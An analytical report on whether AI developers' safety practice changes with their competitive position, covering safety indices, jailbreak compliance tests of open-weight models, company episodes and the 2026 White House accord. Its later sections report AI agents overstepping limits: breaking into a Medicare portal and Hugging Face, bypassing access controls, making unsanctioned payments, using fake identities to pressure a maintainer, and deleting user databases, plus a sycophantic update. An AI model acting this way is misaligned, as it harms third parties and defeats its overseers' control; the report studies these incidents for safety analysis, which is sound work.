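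In August, xAI's most capable model so far had a performance score of 53.8% and the lowest security score on the leaderboard. But F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* also gives Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28, more than four times its July score. A change that large in one month suggests the scores depend a lot on how F5 runs the test, so small differences between companies probably mean little.

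### Does money explain the scores?

Safety work may be harder for a small company to afford. Suppose a good safety program costs $200 million a year. That is 2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. Being behind could leave a company with even less money if it deterred customers and investors. This would fit research on airlines and on firms with a lot of debt, which found slightly more accidents and injuries when money was short.

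However, the scores don't follow wealth very closely. Google, Meta and Alibaba can fund their AI work from large, established businesses, but all three scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend much more on investors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also had weak safeguards, despite the company's wealth.

Money might still explain why some of the lowest-scoring companies did so badly. Testing that would require knowing what each company spends on safety, but companies disclose very little about this. The Future of Life Institute couldn't even assess how much the companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft.

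### Country and law

All five companies with published safety frameworks have American owners, while the other four are Chinese or French. American companies may publish more because their customers and regulators, particularly California's, expect it. Chinese companies deal with a different system of national laws, technical standards and official guidance. The reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

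The institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fair. This should have helped them avoid treating a missing American-style document as proof of neglect, but they couldn't learn from it how well a company follows those rules in private.

Differences in law can't explain most of the variation, because American companies alone cover almost the full range of scores, from Anthropic's 2.66 to xAI's 0.65. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world.

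Comparing only the American companies removes much of the effect of country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still score higher on safety than Meta and xAI, as one would expect if followers were less careful. But there are only five companies in this comparison, and if xAI was ahead of Meta in capability, the correlation between capability and safety scores would be at most 0.9 and no longer statistically significant.

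DeepSeek has the lowest score of the three Chinese companies. It was the only company the institute kept in the index despite having no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies in April. This also fits the idea that followers are less careful, but three companies are too few to establish much.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights openly could lower a company's safety scores even if the company is careful. A developer that runs its own service can put filters around a model, watch for suspicious requests and block abusive customers, but it can't do any of this when people run the model on their own computers. Companies behind the frontier may be more likely to release open weights to attract users who would otherwise choose a stronger model.

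Safety scores therefore depend heavily on how testers treat open models. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five tests. The index gives credit for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers.

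This is a realistic way to find out what help a determined attacker could get. But a developer that publishes a good filter alongside its open model scores no better for it, because an attacker could leave the filter out. The scores are therefore better evidence of how hazardous a model is than of how much effort its developer put into safety.

Open models also differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In December, Arena, the company that ranks models by people's preferences, tested 15 of them as agents in an environment with no internet connection. It used 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, involving hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each one five times. According to the Chinese report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1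 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

The highest rate is about twelve times the lowest, so releasing open weights doesn't by itself make a model comply with dangerous requests. Kimi had a low rate even though its developer, Moonshot, is behind the frontier. Inkling's rate was even lower, and its developer isn't among the leaders either. Arena didn't test any closed models, so its results can't show whether either company matches OpenAI or Anthropic.

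Every defense looked weaker under repeated attempts. The average success rate rose from 15% to 28.8% when Arena counted a request as successful if the model complied at least once in five tries. An attacker with an open-weight model can keep trying indefinitely because there is no account for the developer to close.

Developers can also test an open model carefully before they release it. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Any developer behind the frontier with enough staff and computing power could run a similar test. Closed models can have weak safeguards, too. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 both did badly in FAR.AI's tests.

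### Young companies and their founders

The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the youngest of the nine, all founded in 2023. If age and safety were unrelated, the chance of the three youngest companies taking the bottom three places would be 1 in 84. If capability and safety were unrelated, the chance of the three most capable companies taking the top three places would likewise be 1 in 84. On these data alone, age explains the low scores about as well as capability explains the high ones.

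A new company may not have had time to hire specialists, set up whistleblowing channels or build relationships with outside testers. FAR.AI's finding that strong safeguards took more than a year of investment is consistent with this. But time can't fully explain the scores. Anthropic has the highest score and is only two years older than the three failing companies. Alibaba Cloud is much older than Anthropic, yet its score is less than a third of Anthropic's.

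Founders' values may matter more than a company's position in the race. Former OpenAI employees set up Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its central purpose, and it might have scored well whatever its position. The reviewers accused Mistral's leaders of downplaying the risks of frontier AI and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If these differences date from when the companies were founded, the companies' positions in 2026 can't have caused them.

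Values are very hard to measure, though. The institute's reviewers found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match what the companies did. Also, if Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire talented researchers, its values could have improved both its safety score and its models. Safety and capability would then rise together even if falling behind had no effect on how careful developers were.

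Comparing companies at a single date can't separate these possibilities. A better test would follow the same company as its position changes, since its founders and country usually stay the same.

### Rewards for disclosure

All five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey scored higher than all four that didn't. The institute counts answering the survey as one of its ten indicators of information sharing, and the answers also gave reviewers evidence for grades in other domains. A company could lose marks in several domains for not disclosing work it had done. The institute acknowledges that it can't reliably distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

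The reviewers' views could also have influenced the results. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge such risks, so a company whose leaders think the risks are small would lose marks for saying so, even if it tested its models thoroughly.

One way to estimate the effect of disclosure is to compare domains. On information sharing, the top three companies' grades average 1.95 points higher than those of the other six. On current harms, which the institute grades more on demonstrated results than on promises, the gap is 1.43 points, about a quarter smaller.

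Even the smaller gap is an imperfect measure of how careful companies are, because the "Current harms" category includes lawsuits and other incidents, and a company with many users will probably have more of them. For example, the reviewers considered wrongful-death claims involving OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. A little-known company could have avoided such claims only because fewer vulnerable people used its products, so adjusting for the number of users might widen the gap between the leaders and the rest.

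OpenAI and Anthropic did best in both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests, which don't depend on what companies disclose, so their lead can't be due only to better disclosure. Disclosure may have mattered more for the companies in the middle. Meta has published a safety framework and ranks fourth overall, but it got a D− for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, both got a C−.

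## Do AI developers change their safety practice when they fall behind or pull ahead?

Falling behind has sometimes made AI developers less careful. The clearest case is Google, which loosened its reviews after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But developers have also loosened their rules while at or near the frontier, and Meta's safety grades rose after its models fell behind.

Following one developer over time gives stronger evidence than comparing several on one date, because the developer's founders, country and original values stay roughly the same. If a company tests its models for 40 days when it is level with its rivals and for 25 days when it trails them, these factors are unlikely to explain the difference.

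Other things change too, though. Testing tools get faster for everyone, models become more dangerous, and companies replace their executives. A developer may also take the lead because it skipped tests, so the order of events matters.

| Episode | Position | Safety practice | Which changed first | Documents linking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Lost ground to ChatGPT | Faster reviews, more tolerance of risk | Position | Yes |
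| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Lead shrank | Tests went from months to days | Practice, at least in part | Partly |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 overtook its best model | Hurried release, but no known cut in safety tests | Position | Only for the hurry |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Fell back after Llama 4 | More automated reviews, later a fuller safety framework | Position, for the framework | No |
| xAI, July 2025 | Briefly led one index | System card six weeks late | Neither clearly | No |
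| Anthropic, February 2026 | Near the front, no clear change | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Not applicable | Yes, executives cited rivals |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Narrow lead | Delayed training its next model | Position | No |

### Google after ChatGPT

Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, but hadn't opened it to the general public. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had explained to staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because people trusted its answers.

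That caution didn't last long. The New York Times reported on December 21 that Google's management had declared a "code red." In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. A "green lane" would speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. According to the Times, two of Google's reviewers had recommended against the release because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, the head of the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks to the document. Google called Bard an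 experiment and at first limited how many people could use it.

Google's case is the best evidence that falling behind makes a developer less careful. Google changed its practice within weeks of falling behind, and the presentation links the two. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hadn't changed either, and they came back to help plan the response.

But it is less clear that Google was behind in capability, since its unreleased models were probably about as good as the one ChatGPT used. Google had lost public attention and feared losing its search business, in which it was by far the leader. It was therefore a follower in chatbots and a threatened leader in search. ChatGPT's success had also shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which gave Google a reason to worry less about its reputation even if it felt no competitive pressure.

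Google had another lapse two years later, when it was moving ahead. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately topped Arena's popularity ranking. Google published no safety documentation for about three weeks, explaining that the release was experimental. Publishing documentation late is a smaller lapse than overruling a reviewer, but falling behind can't explain the delay.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

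In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People who knew about the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

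Competition was getting stronger. DeepSeek had surprised the industry in January with R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded publicly that the company would "pull up some releases." Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

OpenAI had already shortened its safety tests by spring 2024, when it still led most rankings. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week that spring. Employees described pressure to meet a launch date that managers had already set. Stronger competition in 2025 may have made the problem worse.

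OpenAI clearly fell behind for a time that November, when Google's Gemini 3 overtook its best model on many benchmarks. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model.

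The memo explains why OpenAI was in a hurry, but it doesn't show that the company tested GPT-5.2 less carefully. OpenAI published safety results on the day of the release, and the work it postponed was commercial. Postponing that work is the kind of quick remedy, close to existing practice, that one would expect early in problemistic search.

One of those remedies could still have affected safety. The Journal reported that Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through better use of "user signals", or information about which answers people like. In April 2025 OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings. A developer trying to win back users could make its product more harmful in this way without cutting back on testing.

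More recent evidence comes from a time when OpenAI was at or near the frontier. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing of models and that the company had ignored employees' concerns about security. Months later, OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

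After the hack became public, OpenAI seemed to become more careful. On September 28, 2026, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The next day Altman said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI's rank had changed little, so the hack and the criticism that followed are more likely explanations than a change in rank. Uber, too, restored its safeguards only after the crash in Tempe.

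### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The models disappointed many developers, and Meta put off releasing the largest one. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

Meta loosened its safety practice in some ways and tightened it in others. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features for Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so that its teams could release them faster. Those plans covered much more than AI, and NPR did not link them to Llama 4. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it made open. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Meta had since published a more detailed safety framework and extended its rewards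 for finding flaws to cover catastrophic risks.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card. Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index that day, so the most visible lapse came just as xAI was taking the lead on one measure. xAI published a system card and a final safety framework on August 20. It had promised the framework by May.

The missing card was probably consistent with xAI's earlier behavior. In a review completed before Grok 4 came out, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could help cause large-scale harm. xAI therefore disclosed little about dangerous abilities both when it was further behind and after it caught up. This suggests that the company's character influenced its disclosure more than its distance from the frontier did.

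Three editions of the institute's index show what happened afterward. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) gives the order for December 2025. The last column shows the change in overall score, calculated from the two July editions, on the institute's 0-to-4 scale.

| Developer | Rank, July 2025 | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Change in score over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.02 |
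| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 7 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 5 | 6 | 4 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 5 | 5 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 7 | 8 | +0.10 |

xAI's fall is more unusual than Meta's rise. Meta moved up the ranking, but its score rose only about as much as those of Google and Z.ai, whose ranks hardly changed. xAI would have kept fourth place if its score had risen by 0.18, the average gain for the other six developers.

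Both changes may be partly due to disclosure. Kulp reported that Meta was the only American company in the December 2025 index that hadn't answered the institute's survey. By July 2026, Meta had answered and xAI had not, and the two companies had swapped places in the ranking.

The institute also changed its method between editions. It used 33 indicators in July 2025 and 37 a year later, and only four of the six original reviewers remained on the panel. These differences could explain small changes in score like Meta's, but probably not a drop as large as xAI's when every other company's score rose. Between the last two editions, xAI also faced investigations in several countries because Grok had produced sexualized images of real people.

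Meta's record counts against the idea that followers become less careful. The institute stopped gathering evidence for the first of these editions in late June 2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed, so Meta was already behind at the start of the period in which its score rose. Meta responded to the shortfall mainly by reorganizing, which fits what mutual fund managers did when they trailed outside competitors.

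xAI fits the idea better, since it led one index in July 2025 and was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by late 2026. But it isn't clear that its position got worse before its safety practice did, and no published document connects them.

### Anthropic near the front

Anthropic's original safety framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with a version without that commitment. Anthropic was near the frontier at the time, and no rival had recently pulled far ahead of it.

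Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did cite rivals, though, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

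TIME also reported that Anthropic had retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise does not require Anthropic to slow down when its leaders think it is behind.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. These four companies rank highest in the institute's index, so the retreat was not limited to careless companies or those behind the frontier. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to weaken.

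Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down, postponing pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

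In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a company in the lead can do more to move others toward safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. For example, he says that Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a follower could improve its safety practice by copying the leader, whether or not its own position changes.

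Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the runner-up were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half the lead.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on the technology itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the model can be trained with better methods when training starts.

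Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up. The forecasters estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. They estimate that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by about three and a half to five months.

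Anthropic's delay of a few days doesn't show that it would give up its lead. Still, it had little to gain commercially from starting late, and a company rushing to defend its position probably wouldn't have delayed. Anthropic may also have had other motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned investors in its prospectus about unpredictable legal claims, so it had reasons both to be responsible and to appear so.

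Anthropic's two decisions also moved its safety practice in different directions, although its position relative to competitors had hardly changed between them. A count of leaders that became more careful would include or exclude Anthropic depending on the month in which the count was made.

### Clauses about rivals

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI published one in April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's shorter tests. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

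To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

By October 2024, Anthropic had a similar clause that applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did.

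The reasoning concerns the harm a developer adds. Suppose weaker safeguards would allow 100 attacks a year using the developer's model. If no one else offers a comparable model, the developer adds all 100. If a rival already offers one without safeguards, perhaps 90 of those attacks would have happened anyway using the rival's model, and the developer adds only 10.

This argument fails if the rival's model is much weaker, because attackers can't do the same things with it. A leader therefore can't use the argument for a new model until a follower catches up with that model. Catching up takes months, according to the estimates for open-weight models, and takes longer for hacking than for general ability. A follower could invoke the clause as soon as it reaches the threshold if a developer ahead of it had already released an unprotected model.

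Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of most other developers and have the strongest safeguards. The more likely danger is that a careless follower catches up and gives other companies, including the leader and others that never fell behind, a reason to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than such a rival, which limits how far its own safeguards could fall, but that promise would be easy to keep if the rival had almost no safeguards.

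### The White House accord

Common rules could prevent this by making each developer's safeguards depend less on what its rivals do. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and form a board committee to review the results.

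The accord is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Deadlines for AI companies' safety measures were set in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of that month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

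If the companies keep these promises, the differences between them should narrow because those with the weakest safety practices would improve the most. xAI seems to have had no meaningful safety team, so forming one would be a real change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already do much of what the accord requires.

But each developer writes its own standards. Suppose one developer requires five days of testing and carries out five, while another requires 30 and carries out 25. An auditor who checks each against its own rules would pass the first and fail the second, although the second tested for five times as long. To narrow the gap in safety effort, auditors would need to apply the same standards to every developer and publish enough for outsiders to compare the results.

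If failing an audit cost the developer money or delayed the release, audits might protect AI testers from deadlines, much as unions and insurance costs seem to protect workers from profit targets. Amodei proposes going further than the accord, with a law that would require testing by government agencies or organizations they license and let the government block a dangerous release.

The accord also leaves out many followers. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’*. Mistral and the Chinese developers didn't sign either. Audits could make the American signatories' safety practices more alike without narrowing the gap between them and other developers.

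Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is behind the frontier, reportedly drafted the accord, which he described as "a start." This is surprising if followers depend on lax rules to catch up. However, a follower could favor common rules because they also slow the leader, or because a mild accord makes a strict law less likely.

### A study that could separate position from character

Researchers could test the question properly with a record of every major release by about ten developers over several years. For each release, they would need the date on which the finished model first became available to safety testers and the date on which the public got it. They could then estimate:

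testing days = company + month + b × gap + c × cash + d × capability

The company term is the developer's usual testing time, which reflects its character. The month term accounts for changes that affect all developers, such as faster tools. The gap is how many months the developer trailed the leader when testing began, and cash is how many months it could operate without new investment. The capability term accounts for more dangerous models needing more testing.

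If b were −3, a developer four months behind would test for 12 fewer days than if it were level. Researchers could compare that with the differences between the company terms. If some companies usually tested for 30 days longer than others, a company's character would matter more than a four-month gap. Researchers should also estimate the effect separately for small, moderate and large gaps, because several models predict that a moderate gap creates the most pressure.

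Cause and effect are still hard to separate, because a developer that cuts its tests moves up the ranking. Researchers can address this by studying rivals' launches. When a competitor releases a strong model while a developer is testing its own, the developer falls further behind for reasons unrelated to how careful it has been. If developers set a planned release date before testing starts, researchers can check whether those surprised by a rival bring the date forward more often than the others do.

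Meta replaced the head of its AI work after Llama 4, so any change in its safety practice under the new head, Alexandr Wang, may be an indirect effect of falling behind. If so, controlling for the change in leadership would remove part of the effect that the study is trying to measure.

The study would need many releases. Suppose ten developers each make six releases a year, half of them soon after a rival's launch, and a company's testing time typically varies by 15 days for other reasons. Researchers would then have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 11 days with one year of data, or about six days with three years. These figures treat every release as independent, so the real study would probably need more releases to detect effects of the same size.

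Testing time alone could be misleading if developers automate their tests at different rates. Researchers should also record how many outside groups examined each model, how late the system card was, and whether the developer had fixed publicly known attacks before the release. They could find the last two in public records. Developers keep most testing dates private, but the auditors they hire under the accord could collect the dates in a common format and release them without the companies' names.

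## Can the leader be more dangerous even if it is more careful?

Yes, a careful developer can do more damage than a careless one if its models are more capable or more people use them. OpenAI and Anthropic do best in most safety comparisons, yet in 2026 both reported that agents running on their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems.

Developers behind the leader create a different danger. They reach similar abilities a few months later, often with weaker safeguards, and those that publish their model weights can't take them back. Whether this danger is worse than the leader's depends partly on what everyone else does in those months.

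### Expected harm

A simple formula separates carelessness from danger:

expected harm = chance of failure per use × average harm per failure × number of uses

Safety effort mostly lowers the chance of failure. A more capable model can still do more harm when it fails, and a widely used one has more opportunities to fail. The table gives an invented example for one month.

| | Leader | Follower | Follower with ten times the use |
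|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million uses | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average harm per failure | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Uses | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $2 million | $20 million |

The leader causes five times as much harm as the follower, even though the follower's model fails five times as often per use. If nothing else changes, the follower will cause more harm than the leader once its model passes 500 million uses a month, which might happen if it charges less. If the follower's use grows tenfold, it will cause twice as much harm as the leader.

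A customer and a government could therefore worry about different companies. The leader's model causes an average of one cent of harm per use, compared with two cents for the follower's, so the customer is safer with the leader. The government has more reason to worry about the leader as long as its model causes more harm in total.

Observed averages can miss rare disasters. Suppose the leader's model is used a billion times a month, and one in a trillion uses causes $100 billion of harm. Such disasters would add $100 million to its expected monthly harm, ten times as much as all its ordinary failures, but they would happen only about once in 83 years. Several years without one would therefore be little evidence that the risk was absent.

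The formula also works better for accidents, which can happen to any user, than for deliberate misuse, because attackers choose their model. They will probably pick one that is good enough for the job and has safeguards that are easy to get around, so a careless developer with few customers could still attract most of the attackers.

### New abilities appear at the frontier

The first developer to train a model with a new ability has the least experience to go on. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model "whose properties nobody yet knows." The second danger exists even if the model never has a customer. Gan's scenario assumes that each accounts for half the risk of catastrophe. A follower can learn from the leader's failures, as Boeing learned from those of the Comet, an earlier jet airliner, but the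 follower's own model may still have unexpected properties.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how precautions can fall behind. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

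AISI had allowed internet access in earlier tests because it considered the risk acceptable, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its precautions had been adequate for weaker models. The leader and anyone who tests its models will usually be the first to discover that an old precaution no longer works.

Mythos took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, but that rate probably overstates how readily it behaves this way. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and a setup error made the task seem impossible in some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the company's general-release models have the filters that AISI had switched off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026)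 replayed the test in simulation and found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos.

### Models that only the developer can use

Developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to manage and report the risks of this internal use. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggested that companies might put fewer safety constraints on these models than on public ones, but called the idea speculative because outsiders knew so little.

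On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get private data from one Australian government body and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal on September 10, 83 days after the breach.

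By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In one, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In another, a model being tested made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical.

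The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The models it tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

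If he is right, a long testing period carries a risk that comparisons of safety effort usually leave out. Two more months of testing give a developer more time to find problems before release, but they are also two more months in which the model could cause harm from inside the company. The extra time makes people safer only if the developer contains the model well during testing.

### More users

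Leaders may also cause more everyday harm because more people rely on their models. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and entire business databases without users' consent. The same fault in a model with fewer users would have destroyed less data.

This is the weakest part of the case against leaders, because the developer with the most capable model doesn't always have the most users. People may give a more capable agent more access to their files and accounts, which would raise the harm from each failure, but no one has published the figures needed to compare developers.

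### Counting incidents

Almost all these cases involve two companies, partly because those companies searched for incidents and published what they found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by the nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that come from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards and three are from an OpenAI blog post. These counts partly reflect what each company disclosed, so they don't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or that other developers are safe. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

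The number of incidents a developer finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that never searched would have reported none of these incidents.

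Suppose a leader has 20 incidents and finds 80% of them, while a follower has 60 and finds 5%. The leader reports 16 and the follower reports 3, although the follower had three times as many incidents. A developer of open-weight models may find even fewer, because it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

Incident totals can also jump long after the incidents happened. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The four cases it added in one week of October had all happened in June. Counting by publication date would have made OpenAI's safety appear to worsen in the autumn, when the company was tightening its controls.

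Leaders don't disclose everything willingly, either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki for their own purposes. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that the company refused to answer.

The best reason to worry about leaders is that they meet new dangers first, and that doesn't depend on these counts. The Medicare breach happened, even if other developers may have had incidents they didn't disclose. But it's hard to tell how much of the danger came from being ahead and how much from ordinary carelessness. After these incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and began monitoring all of those runs for misbehavior, both of which it could have done earlier. A follower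 whose agents reach the same level a few months later could have the same kind of accident if it hasn't taken these precautions, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### The same ability with weaker safeguards

In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the most capable models have consistently been closed. Attackers who wanted the best tool therefore had to get past a developer's filters and account checks. They no longer have to once a follower releases a similar model without effective safeguards.

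Suppose 100 attacks a month would succeed if a new ability were available without safeguards, and the leader's safeguards stop 95 of them. Over four months, 20 attacks succeed. A follower then releases a model with the same ability and no safeguards. If nothing else has changed, the follower's model enables another 20 attacks in about six days.

The leader bears some responsibility for this, because followers learn from its work. But slowing the leader down wouldn't necessarily help. In Gan's scenario, two rules that lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe raise the world's overall chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a follower catch up when AI systems are already very dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower learns half as much from each month of safety research as the leader does. After a year, that research cuts the hazard at any given level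 of capability to about 36% of its original value for the leader and about 60% for the follower. The result therefore depends partly on assuming that followers are less safe. Theoretical models in which only the frontier is hazardous leave out the risk from followers.

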